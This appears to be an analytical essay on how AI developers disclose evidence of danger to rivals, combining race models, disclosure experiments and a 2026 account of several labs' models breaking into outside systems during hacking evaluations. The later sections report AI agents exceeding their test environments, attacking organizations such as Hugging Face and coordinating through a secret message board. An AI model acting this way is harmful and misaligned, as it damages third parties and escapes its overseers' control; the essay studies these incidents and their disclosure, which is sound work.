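Evidence of danger is often also evidence of capability. If developer A shows its rival B logs of A's model breaking into a secure network, B learns that such models may be dangerous and that A has one. So A has to consider how B will respond to learning about A's position in the race.

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2022) study races in which each developer trades safety against performance and a disaster would harm everyone. They compare three cases: nobody knows any developer's capability, each developer knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. They find that making private information public increases the danger only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

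Publicizing the gap between developers can help or harm safety because it may reveal either a wide gap or a close race. Suppose each is equally likely, and cutting corners on safety benefits a developer only if the race is close. Developers who know the gap will cut corners half the time. Developers who don't know it will always cut corners if an even chance of a close race makes that worthwhile, and never if it does not. Telling them the gap would make those who always cut corners safer and those who never do more dangerous.

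In this model, developers have private information about capability but not about how dangerous the technology is. The results are therefore relevant to a side effect of sharing a warning, which is that it can also reveal capability. If B had assumed that A was far behind, B could infer from an alarming incident at A that the race is close and take less care, even if B also revises its view of the risk.

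*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which all laboratories know the hazard and choose how much computing power to put into capability research. In the main scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months.

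If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace without a rule requiring it. None could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added, because its findings would advance all of them at once. Publishing research closes the gap between laboratories, whereas learning that a rival is close behind leaves the gap in place. A warning that proves what A's model can do without revealing how A built it would disclose the gap without closing it.

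Gan also finds that if one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only partway. The figures depend on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and are illustrative, not estimates. Gan notes that real open releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals, so they fall well short of the model's ideal.

### Whether a warning can speed up a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not frighten developers into slowing down, though some people hope it would. In one version of his model, greater fear of disaster makes developers move faster.

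Two players are each ready to deploy a powerful AI system. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of a safe system, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss to each player from a disaster, I the cost of deploying, and S the follower's share of the prize. Then

leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys if leading is better than following. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out, and the player deploys when V is above

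I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), I is 9, D is 50 and π is 0.9. The threshold for deploying is then 10. If V is 12, the leader expects to lose 3.2 and the follower expects to lose 5, so each would rather deploy than let the other do it. If D doubles to 100, the losses grow to 8.2 and 10, but each would still rather deploy. Tan calls the range of values in which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", which widens as D grows.

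The algebra is correct, but D is the size of a disaster, and warning evidence usually changes how likely one is. The probability of safety, π, does not cancel, because a developer wins the prize only if its system works safely. If a warning lowers π from 0.9 to 0.6 for both players, the deployment threshold rises from 10 to 15, and neither will deploy a system worth 12. Warnings can therefore delay deployment in Tan's model, although much less than they would if each developer compared deploying with a world in which nobody deployed.

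That comparison is the main point of dispute. Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys, with the same chance of disaster. If waiting might lead the other player to wait too, a player with a system worth 12 would be comparing a loss of 3.2 from deploying with possibly no loss from waiting. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that Tan discusses, restraint is stable if the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their players choose before the race begins, whereas his are already racing and must expect the rival to accelerate. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model also describes a race in progress, but in it a higher hazard favors restraint because firms can see and respond to each other's choices. Tan's conclusion therefore depends on rivals being unable to respond to restraint, not just on the race having started.

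His prediction that fear speeds up the race requires a further assumption, that each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. A player then has an extra reason to deploy first, because it believes it would be protecting everyone from the rival's system. With S = 0, the threshold becomes

(I − D × (π_self − π_rival)) ÷ π_self

and a larger D now lowers it. Tan calls this the savior's trap. In his model the players simply hold these beliefs. They do not receive private evidence or learn from what the other discloses.

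If we add such evidence, it again matters whether A's alarm is evidence about A's model alone or about a method that both companies use. Suppose B initially gives both systems a 0.9 chance of being safe, so its threshold is 10, and D is again 50. If the alarm makes B lower its estimate to 0.8 for A's system alone, B's threshold falls to 4.4, and B rushes to deploy before A can. If B attributes the alarm to the common method and lowers both estimates to 0.8, its threshold rises to about 11.3.

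Fudenberg and Koh describe another way for bad news to prolong a race, in an extension of *Racing to Ruin*. Suppose that stopping does not remove the danger, because systems that already exist might still cause a disaster. A firm then stops only when the proportional gain from further progress is no more than

λ′ ÷ (r + λ)

where λ is the present hazard and λ′ is the rate at which further development would increase it. Take a gain of 0.5, a discount rate of 0.1 and λ′ = 0.2. If the present hazard is 0.2, the expression equals 0.67 and the firm stops. If the hazard is 0.5, it equals 0.33 and the firm carries on, because it has less of a future left to protect. In such a world, evidence that the next system will be much more dangerous than the present one encourages a rival to stop, but evidence that today's systems are already dangerous encourages it to continue.

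## Laboratory experiments on disclosure

Theories of disclosure assume that developer A slants its evidence whenever that benefits it, and that its rival B corrects for this exactly. Economists have tested both assumptions, mostly on students. Most senders behave roughly as predicted, though some are more scrupulous. Receivers usually correct for the slant, but not enough.

### Choosing which balls to show

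In 2023, Farina and colleagues tested cherry-picking on 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. In their game, a computer chooses a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and draws N balls from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. In the red urn, 45% of the balls are marked A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. The yellow urn has the reverse proportions, from 10% A to 45% D. The sender sees the color of the urn and all N balls, and can show up to K of them to the receiver. The receiver then estimates the probability that the urn is red.

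The sender earns one point for each percentage point in that estimate, whatever the color of the urn. The receiver has a better chance of winning 100 points if the estimate is more accurate. The sender is therefore like a developer that wants to alarm its rival whether or not the danger is real. If a red urn stands for a dangerous system, a ball marked A is an alarm about as strong as the one in the first section's example.

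Each student kept the same role for 30 rounds and played each round with a randomly chosen partner. After every round, both players saw the color of the urn and all the balls the sender could have shown. Students earned $30.51 on average, including $10 for turning up. Farina and colleagues compared six versions of the game, in which K was 1 or 3 and N was equal to K, 10 or 50. Both players always knew K and N. The results below are from the last 15 rounds, after players had time to learn.

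| Balls the sender could show | Share of these the sender showed | Average grade of the balls | Receivers' average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 66% | 2.3 | 7 points |
| 1 of 10 | 100% | 3.6 | 12 points |
| 1 of 50 | 100% | 3.6 | 10 points |
| 3 of 3 | 63% | 2.3 | 5 points |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 3.2 | 5 points |
| 3 of 50 | 97% | 3.5 | 12 points |

In the grade, an A is worth 4, a B 3, a C 2 and a D 1. A ball that the sender left out counts as a D. A sender who showed balls at random would average 2.5.

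Senders with no spare balls withheld about a third of what they could have shown. Those with ten or fifty balls withheld almost nothing, because they nearly always had something favorable to show. Across all six versions, 24% of senders followed the predicted strategy exactly in all of the last 15 rounds, and 56% did so in at least 80% of them.

When senders could show three balls out of fifty, a minority of 17% showed their best balls if the urn was red but often showed their worst ones if it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception averse. Senders in this game can't lie, since every ball is real, but they can mislead by choosing which balls to show, and these senders seemed unwilling to do that. They earned less money as a result, about 51 points per round compared with 65 for senders who always showed their best balls. When senders had only ten balls to pick from,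 9% were deception averse, and they earned 32 points compared with 60.

These scruples made the evidence more informative than the theory predicts. When a sender shows one ball out of fifty, the theory predicts a correlation of only 0.06 between the color of the urn and the best possible estimate. With the senders' actual choices, the correlation was 0.38.

But a scrupulous minority would make a selected warning between AI developers only slightly more credible. In the earlier example, one alarm picked from fifty tests leaves B's estimate of the danger at about 10%. If 17% of developers refused to show an alarm when they knew their system was safe, the estimate would rise to about 12%. About 74% would have to refuse for the alarm to raise B's estimate to its 30% threshold. The senders in the experiment also knew the color of the urn. A's engineers may not know whether their system is dangerous,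 so they could mislead B without feeling that they were deceiving anyone.

### How receivers read selected evidence

Receivers who saw a single ball marked A put the probability of a red urn at 82% on average if that was the sender's only ball, and at 64% if the sender had picked it from fifty. The first estimate is correct for a ball drawn at random. The second would be too high if every sender had been fully selective, because almost any urn yields at least one A in fifty draws, so the right answer would be about 50%.

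Some senders were not fully selective, so Farina and colleagues compared each estimate with how often the urn was red when senders showed those balls. Receivers' estimates were too high in all six versions, though the evidence is weaker for three balls out of ten. When the sender had spare balls, receivers lowered their estimates for messages with the same average grade by about two-thirds as much as they should have, or four-fifths for three balls out of ten.

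Making two-thirds of the right correction could be enough in some cases. In the earlier example, one alarm raises B's estimate to 36% if it comes from a single planned test, but should raise it to only 15% if A picked it from ten tests. A receiver that made two-thirds of the correction would estimate about 22%. It would still not pause at a threshold of 30%, but at a threshold of 20% it would pause whenever A had an alarm to show, which would be for nearly 70% of all systems.

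When the sender showed nothing, receivers made errors of about the same size, overestimating by 10 points if the sender had one ball and by 15 if the sender had three. Selection still caused more error overall, because senders with many balls selected in nearly every round, while those with no spare balls withheld some or all of them much less often. Farina and colleagues suggest that both errors could have a single cause, which is that some receivers take what they see at face value and infer nothing from what is missing, while others correctly allow for the sender's motives.

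Because of these mistakes, receivers did not use all the information senders gave them. When senders picked three balls from fifty, a perfect reader's guesses would have had a correlation of 0.39 with the truth, but the receivers' guesses had a correlation of only 0.15. Seeing three balls instead of one raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62 when the sender had ten balls, but made no clear difference when the sender had fifty.

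*An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023) also found that receivers correct too little when human senders manipulate evidence. The economist Christopher Cotton, who discussed an early version of the paper in 2017, describes a game in which a researcher draws one piece of evidence and then either reports it or draws a second piece to report instead. The published experiment compares senders with and without private information, and human senders with robots. Human senders manipulated the evidence as the theory predicted. Differences between the versions of the experiment mostly went in the predicted direction, and receivers sometimes gained from the manipulation despite correcting too little for it. This fits the theoretical result that a small pool of evidence can be more informative than a single random result.

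### Why compulsory disclosure does little against selection

A law requiring every sender to show exactly K balls would hardly affect senders with ten or fifty balls, who already show nearly that many and would still choose the best ones. Similarly, a rule requiring AI developers to publish ten test results for each model would reveal little about a company that had run two hundred tests and could choose which ten to publish.

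The law would affect senders with no spare balls more, since they withhold about a third of their balls. It would stop some from hiding bad evidence, but it would also force a deception-averse sender with a yellow urn to show a misleading A, even though silence would have given the receiver a better idea of the truth. Farina and colleagues calculate that the two effects roughly cancel. The correlation a perfect reader could achieve would fall slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44 with one ball and from 0.73 to 0.69 with three.

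Real receivers might benefit a little from compulsory disclosure, because they interpret unselected evidence more accurately than they interpret silence. Farina and colleagues simulated compulsory disclosure for the game with one ball. The correlation between receivers' estimates and the truth stayed at 0.32 if they interpreted each ball as they had before, and rose to 0.34 if they learned to interpret it correctly on average.

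A direct ban on selecting evidence would be hard to enforce. To detect selection, a regulator would need to audit how the sender chose its evidence, or see enough of the sender's reports to find a pattern that chance could not explain.

### Reading silence too kindly

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether receivers draw the right conclusion from silence. At Harvard Business School, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds of a game. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. These figures are from the 2018 revision of the working paper.

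If unraveling worked perfectly, senders would reveal every number above 1, and receivers would take silence to mean 1. Senders did report 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s more than 80% of the time, but only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s. Receivers knew that silence was a bad sign but overestimated the numbers being withheld.

| Sessions | Average number behind silence | Average guess after silence | The same averages in the last 15 rounds |
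|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 1.73 | 2.24 | 1.59 and 2.18 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 1.80 | 2.28 | 1.67 and 2.09 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.46 and 1.50 |

Receivers without feedback guessed above 2 on average after silence, so a sender with a 2 did better to hide it. In the sessions with fixed roles, senders estimated the average guess after silence at 2.27, which was almost exactly right. Receivers predicted senders' behavior less accurately. They thought senders reported 27% of 2s, when the true figure was 42%, so they overestimated how often silence hid a 2.

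In the sessions with feedback, players learned the secret number after every round. By the last 15 rounds, receivers had almost stopped overestimating, and senders had begun to reveal more 2s. Jin and colleagues also showed players how often senders in their session had reported each number, but this did not improve the guesses. When they multiplied the payoffs by ten for one extra decision, receivers still lost about 9% of what they could have earned, compared with 10.5% before.

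Yet the receivers in Farina and colleagues' experiment got feedback after every round and still interpreted silence too favorably. One possible reason is that their evidence was noisier. A sender who hides a bad ball may still have a red urn, so the receiver learns less from one round. Another possible reason is that these receivers never played as senders, while everyone who got feedback in Jin and colleagues' experiment switched between roles and had probably hidden a few low numbers themselves.

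Receivers in both experiments made mistakes that helped the sender. Someone who made the same mistakes about a developer's silence would overestimate the safety of a developer that wants to look safe, and would worry too much when one that wants to raise the alarm says nothing. Few rivals or regulators get the quick, repeated feedback that corrected the error, and one late disclosure, such as Google's about Gemini, gives them little to learn from.

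Some earlier experiments came closer to the theory. According to Jin and colleagues, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) found that disclosure unraveled in auctions where sellers could reveal an item's quality, and Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz (1999) found that sellers' reports converged on the theoretical prediction. Jin and colleagues add that bidding in auctions can introduce other biases. Farina and colleagues list studies in which senders concealed too much, including a labor-market experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) and a study by Farina and Leccese (2024) on disclosing information with more than one dimension. In the labor-market experiment, a computer with a fixed strategy played the receiver, so credulous receivers cannot be the only cause of excess concealment.

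Jin and colleagues cite similar evidence from outside the laboratory. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo studied films that studios withhold from critics before release, and found that these films tend to be worse but audiences do not fully realize it.

### The same game when senders can lie

Jin and colleagues borrowed much of their design from a cheap-talk experiment by Cai and Wang (2006), in which the sender also told the receiver about a secret number but was free to lie. In such games, senders usually reveal more than the theory predicts, and receivers trust them more than they should. Cai and Wang attributed the excess honesty to a dislike of lying.

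People seem more honest than theory predicts when they can lie, and more secretive than it predicts when they can't. Farina and colleagues attribute much of this contrast to differences in the predictions themselves. In the usual disclosure game, theory predicts that senders will reveal everything, so any departure looks like secrecy. In a cheap-talk game with a strong conflict of interest, it predicts that they will reveal little, so they can easily be more honest than predicted. In the urn game, the prediction falls between these extremes, and senders departed from it in both directions.

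If AI developers behave like these students, a bare warning from A may contain some information even when the theory predicts it will contain none. But B would also tend to give it too much weight.

### An AI race played for money

Unlike the experiments described so far, the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) involved a race. Participants recruited online each ran a company in a technological race against one other person. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

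The winner then risked losing everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table shows how often players chose Unsafe from the second round on, and each player's expected earnings, in units, if both made the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Expected earnings if both are always Safe | Expected earnings if both are always Unsafe |
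|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

At the highest risk, two players who always chose Safe would have earned about eight times as much as two who always chose Unsafe, yet players chose Unsafe more than half the time. They were tempted to edge ahead because, in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, one Unsafe move against an opponent who always chooses Safe raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

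Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, and in one analysis a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. But in the analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, this effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

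The evidence that falling behind drove unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result was significant only when the analysis accounted for the player's first move. In a simpler analysis averaging over all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

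Players in the experiment could not send messages or hide evidence, and each could see the other's choices, progress and accumulated risk, so it cannot show whether people believe a rival's warnings. It does suggest that believing a warning might not be enough to stop people racing, since many players raced even though they knew their exact risks. However, a setback hurt only the winner, so players did not face a shared catastrophe.

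In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same race with two to five players. They first tested whether the models understood the game, and found that models could recall the rules well but still be poor at keeping track of the race and calculating expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or changing the form of its answers, could also change its later choices. Some of the seven models chose Unsafe at similar overall rates but responded differently to their opponents and to their position in the race. The results are exploratory, and language models that lose track of the game are poor stand-ins for the people who run AI companies.

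### What the experiments leave out

The biggest difference between B and the receivers in the disclosure experiments is that B competes with the sender. The students gained from every accurate estimate and had no reason to prefer a low one. B would lose time by believing A's warning, so it has a motive to find fault with the evidence and might discount the warning too much, whereas the students discounted too little. A sender may also feel less guilty about misleading a competitor than a fellow student. Both differences would make warnings less persuasive than the experiments suggest. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2023) studied competition in the laboratory, but their senders competed with one another, not with the receiver.

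The students also knew what the sender wanted, whereas B may not know which way A is slanting its evidence. B's errors would probably be larger and could go in either direction. B may fully believe a selectively disclosed warning if it takes A for an honest company, or ignore a real warning if it thinks A is trying to frighten customers into buying its product.

Farina and colleagues told receivers how many balls the sender had (N), so that wrong guesses about N would not affect the results. Developers usually don't know each other's N. Receivers who neglect selection even when they know N would probably neglect it more if nothing reminded them of it. A suspicious receiver might instead assume that N was very large and ignore everything it was shown.

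Being able to hide the number of tests can hurt the sender too, at least if the receiver is rational. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, model a sender who announces one test in advance but can secretly run more. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many more, and hidden tests could benefit the sender, the sender always does worse than if it could commit to running only the announced test.

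Developers should be less credulous than the students, who worked alone, because a team of experts would read a rival's evidence. Jin and colleagues estimate that most receivers were either almost completely naive about silence or not naive at all, so a team might need only one skeptical member, provided the others listened. But experts would also be better than students at choosing which results to show. They would also have less practice, since developers do not exchange thirty warnings in an hour and learn the truth after each. In many of Farina and colleagues' sessions, senders became more selective and receivers more skeptical as the rounds went on. The first serious warnings between developers may therefore resemble the early rounds, when senders were more honest and receivers more often trusted them wrongly. Skills learned in one setting may also not carry over to another. Jin and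 colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Schipper (2018) in which players had trouble applying what they had learned when the range of possible secrets changed.

No experiment can reproduce catastrophic stakes. When Jin and colleagues raised the payoffs tenfold, senders made smaller mistakes but receivers did not clearly improve, which suggests that higher stakes could favor the sender. Scruples might also weaken when honesty requires a larger sacrifice. Deception-averse senders gave up roughly $5 to $10 over a session, whereas an equally scrupulous AI developer might give up its lead. On the other hand, the students who played sender in the urn game lost nothing when the receiver was wrong, while a developer that expects a catastrophe to harm it too has a reason to be accurate.

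## What AI developers have disclosed, and how rivals responded

In 2026, AI models undergoing tests of their hacking ability repeatedly broke into the systems of outside organizations. The competing developers test their models in similar ways, and four of them used the same testing firm, so each had good reason to want to know what the others had found. They disclosed their breaches at different times and in very different detail, two only after someone else had reported them.

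### How the breaches became public

Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data sets, gave the earliest public warning in July, when it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The following week, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI therefore had to decide only whether to admit its part in the attack and how much to explain, not whether to reveal that the attack had happened.

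OpenAI gave its account in stages. On July 28 it added that its models had also got into a few accounts on other online services, and that the most capable model involved was a research prototype it had never planned to release. On August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, it revealed that its agents had coordinated through a secret message board. On August 26 it published a 37-page technical report, described in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13.

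That restriction excluded some of the most useful evidence. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behavior had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI disclosed both facts in its own report, but a rival that wants to search for the same early signs in its own models has to rely mainly on OpenAI's description of them. OpenAI later disclosed that in May its agents had also hacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

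Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models within a week of finding them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into the systems of three organizations, starting in April. The two organizations Anthropic had reached had not noticed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this happened, or about one in 23,500. Rivals therefore know how many runs were reviewed, but not how likely a Claude model is to attack a real system when it gets the opportunity, because many of those runs may have offered no real target.

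Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript from one of the incidents and held back the others for now to protect the victims. It did not choose the incident with the most serious impact, in which a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but its rivals still saw a sample that Anthropic had picked.

All three incidents occurred in tests involving Irregular, an Israeli firm that evaluates AI models. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told four developers about breaches in late July and considered them a single issue. But the developers disclosed them separately, with Google last. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* counts OpenAI among the four. OpenAI's breach in Irregular's tests seems to be separate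 from the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to an internal evaluation.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who made it public first | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | July | By July 21 | Hugging Face, the week before OpenAI | A post on July 21, several updates, a conference talk and a 37-page report |
| Anthropic's models and three organizations | From April | July 24 | Anthropic, on July 30 | An account of each incident, the number of runs reviewed and the promise of one transcript |
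| Meta's model in Irregular's tests | By late July | By late July, when Irregular notified it | Meta, before Google | A description of the case as neither an escape from a secure test nor an advanced attack |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | July, from Irregular | The Wall Street Journal, in September | A statement that named neither the model version nor the companies |

Google knew about its breaches for about seven weeks before the newspaper reported them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports one reason Google gave for not announcing them, which was that it thought its safety checks had worked as intended because the model stopped by itself each time. Engadget reports that Google also thought the breaches had done no harm. RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*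 reports that Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety organization Nightingale Collective, criticized both the delay and how quickly Google ruled out a more serious problem.

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) points out that Google had until then been one of the few AI laboratories not to have disclosed a security lapse. Someone comparing the developers in August could easily have mistaken its silence for a better safety record. Receivers in the laboratory experiments made the same mistake when they interpreted silence too favorably.

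The companies also described their breaches in ways that affect how much a rival should learn from them. Google did not consider its case misalignment, which means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions. Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and noted that its newest model had stopped when it realized its target was real. It also warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. OpenAI, by contrast, admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models' actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks. That admission deserves more weight than a milder description would, because OpenAI had good reason to prefer the milder one. It also matters more than a misconfigured test would to rivals that train their models in similar ways.

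Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, acknowledged in September that OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, and said other companies lacked one too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI was working on a policy.

### Why the announcements came close together

OpenAI's disclosure prompted at least one rival to search its records. Anthropic says it began its review in response to the Hugging Face attack. It started reading transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's post, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27. When it disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30, it urged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

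The same attack led Google to discover its breaches. According to RMF24, Google said it learned of them only in July, when Irregular rechecked its tests because of the news about Hugging Face. Evidence from April and May had therefore gone unnoticed in test records until a competitor's incident prompted a review.

If these accounts are accurate, Anthropic and Google did not know before July that they had a warning, so they were not withholding one. Under Dye's model, Anthropic's review should then have made outsiders more suspicious of every laboratory that stayed silent, because it showed that a search could uncover old incidents within a day.

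Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer offer another possible explanation in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (2011). They assume, as Dye did, that investors do not know whether a company has private information, and they let the company choose when to release it. A company with moderately bad news keeps quiet as long as investors value it more highly than they would if they knew the news. When bad news about the wider market arrives, investors also lower their opinion of companies that have said nothing. A company whose own news is better than investors now fear then releases it immediately. Good news about the market slows disclosure.

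Suppose customers rate a silent developer's safety at 60 out of 100, but would rate it at 50 if they knew about a minor breach, so the developer keeps quiet. A rival then reveals a serious breach, and customers become suspicious of everyone and lower their rating of silent developers to 40. The developer can now raise its rating to 50 by disclosing its own breach.

Anthropic's post fits this explanation in one respect, since it lists several ways its incidents were less serious than OpenAI's. But the model concerns a company that already has bad news and is waiting for the best time to release it, and Anthropic says it published only six days after finding the incidents. Google did have bad news, and it didn't disclose it even after its rivals had disclosed theirs.

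The developers' shared use of Irregular explains most of the cluster of announcements more simply than deliberate timing does. One problem caused breaches at four companies, and Irregular told them all at about the same time. Several announcements would probably have followed even if nobody had thought about timing.

### How rivals received Amodei's warning

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, publicly warned every rival at once. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* identifies two signs of danger he relied on: early indications that AI was improving itself, and the attack on Hugging Face.

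The attack was public knowledge, but outsiders cannot easily check how far AI is improving itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Anthropic had disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. Other leading developers cannot verify that figure directly, but they have a better basis than the public for judging Amodei's claim because they can see whether their own models are taking over a similar share of the work.

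Altman endorsed the essay the same day. He wrote that the need to pace development had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate, but Altman thought they could begin without one.

The essay probably did not change Altman's mind. Axios reports that he had already told reporters about the need to pace development and had discussed it with White House officials. He called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. In April he had dismissed the Mythos warning as marketing. When he explained what had changed since then, he gave more weight to evidence from inside OpenAI than to anything a competitor told him.

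Musk's entire endorsement was "Dario is right." In 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a pause, so he may not have needed persuading. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a major customer for his data center capacity. That gives him a commercial reason to be polite to Anthropic, although he had criticized it before.

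The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft could both endorse Amodei while continuing to promote what they already wanted. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction but its details needed work. He connected it to his company's own proposal for an industry standards body, as Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported independent auditors, but added that open-source models must be able to thrive and a handful of companies must not control the technology.

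The Business Times lists Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, among those who pushed back against new regulation, along with Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Opponents argued, among other things, that companies should be able to regulate themselves. This is mainly a disagreement about policy, since someone could believe every reported breach and still oppose new rules.

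Under Huang's version of self-regulation, companies should run as fast as they can and pause if they feel a product will not be safe, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. This leaves the decision to the company that holds the private warning and would lose out by pausing. It also assumes that the company has noticed the warning, and Anthropic did not notice its own for three months.

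### The charge that warnings are marketing

Evidence that a model is dangerous is often also evidence that it is capable, so a warning can also advertise the model. Huang argued in September that AI laboratories were emphasizing security problems because they planned to sell security products, and asked what better way there was to create demand than to create a problem. OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face gives this charge some support. After describing what its models had done, the company encouraged security teams to apply for access to the models and use them for defense.

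Warnings may also help large developers keep smaller ones out. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the biggest laboratories of asking to bend competition rules so that they could dictate terms to everyone else, and called them a cartel. A coordinated slowdown would suit companies that were already ahead. Quartz similarly criticized an earlier essay by Amodei, from January 2026, for reading partly as a positioning statement.

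The companies' conduct gives critics further grounds for suspicion. The New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. In February, Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The revised promise applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. A company with such a lead gives up the least by pausing, so a pause under this policy would be a weaker signal of danger than one in a close race.

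In effect, the critics treat these warnings as almost no evidence either way. The investor David Sacks also wrote that if companies were really afraid of superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it, without demanding the regulations they preferred.

Sacks's argument does not account for a company that is sincere but afraid of being overtaken. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies state that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement is somewhat better evidence than a chief executive's essay because people from rival companies signed it. But the signatories were not entirely independent of their employers, since Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. An insincere developer could also cite competition as its reason for not slowing down.

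The best case for taking the warnings seriously starts with the incidents. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems independently and had begun containing it before OpenAI got in touch. Hugging Face had no obvious reason to invent an attack that would embarrass it. Several competing developers also had breaches, and Irregular confirmed that it had notified those developers. These incidents are evidence of danger even if every executive who cites them hopes to profit by it.

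Unlike ordinary advertising, the disclosures also came with a damaging admission and disruptions to the companies' work. OpenAI had to admit that it had lost control of its own models, and it tightened its controls, which slowed its research. It also paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found signs of a problem. All of this would have made sense if the companies believed the danger was real, though some of it would also have made sense if they only wanted to limit their legal liability.

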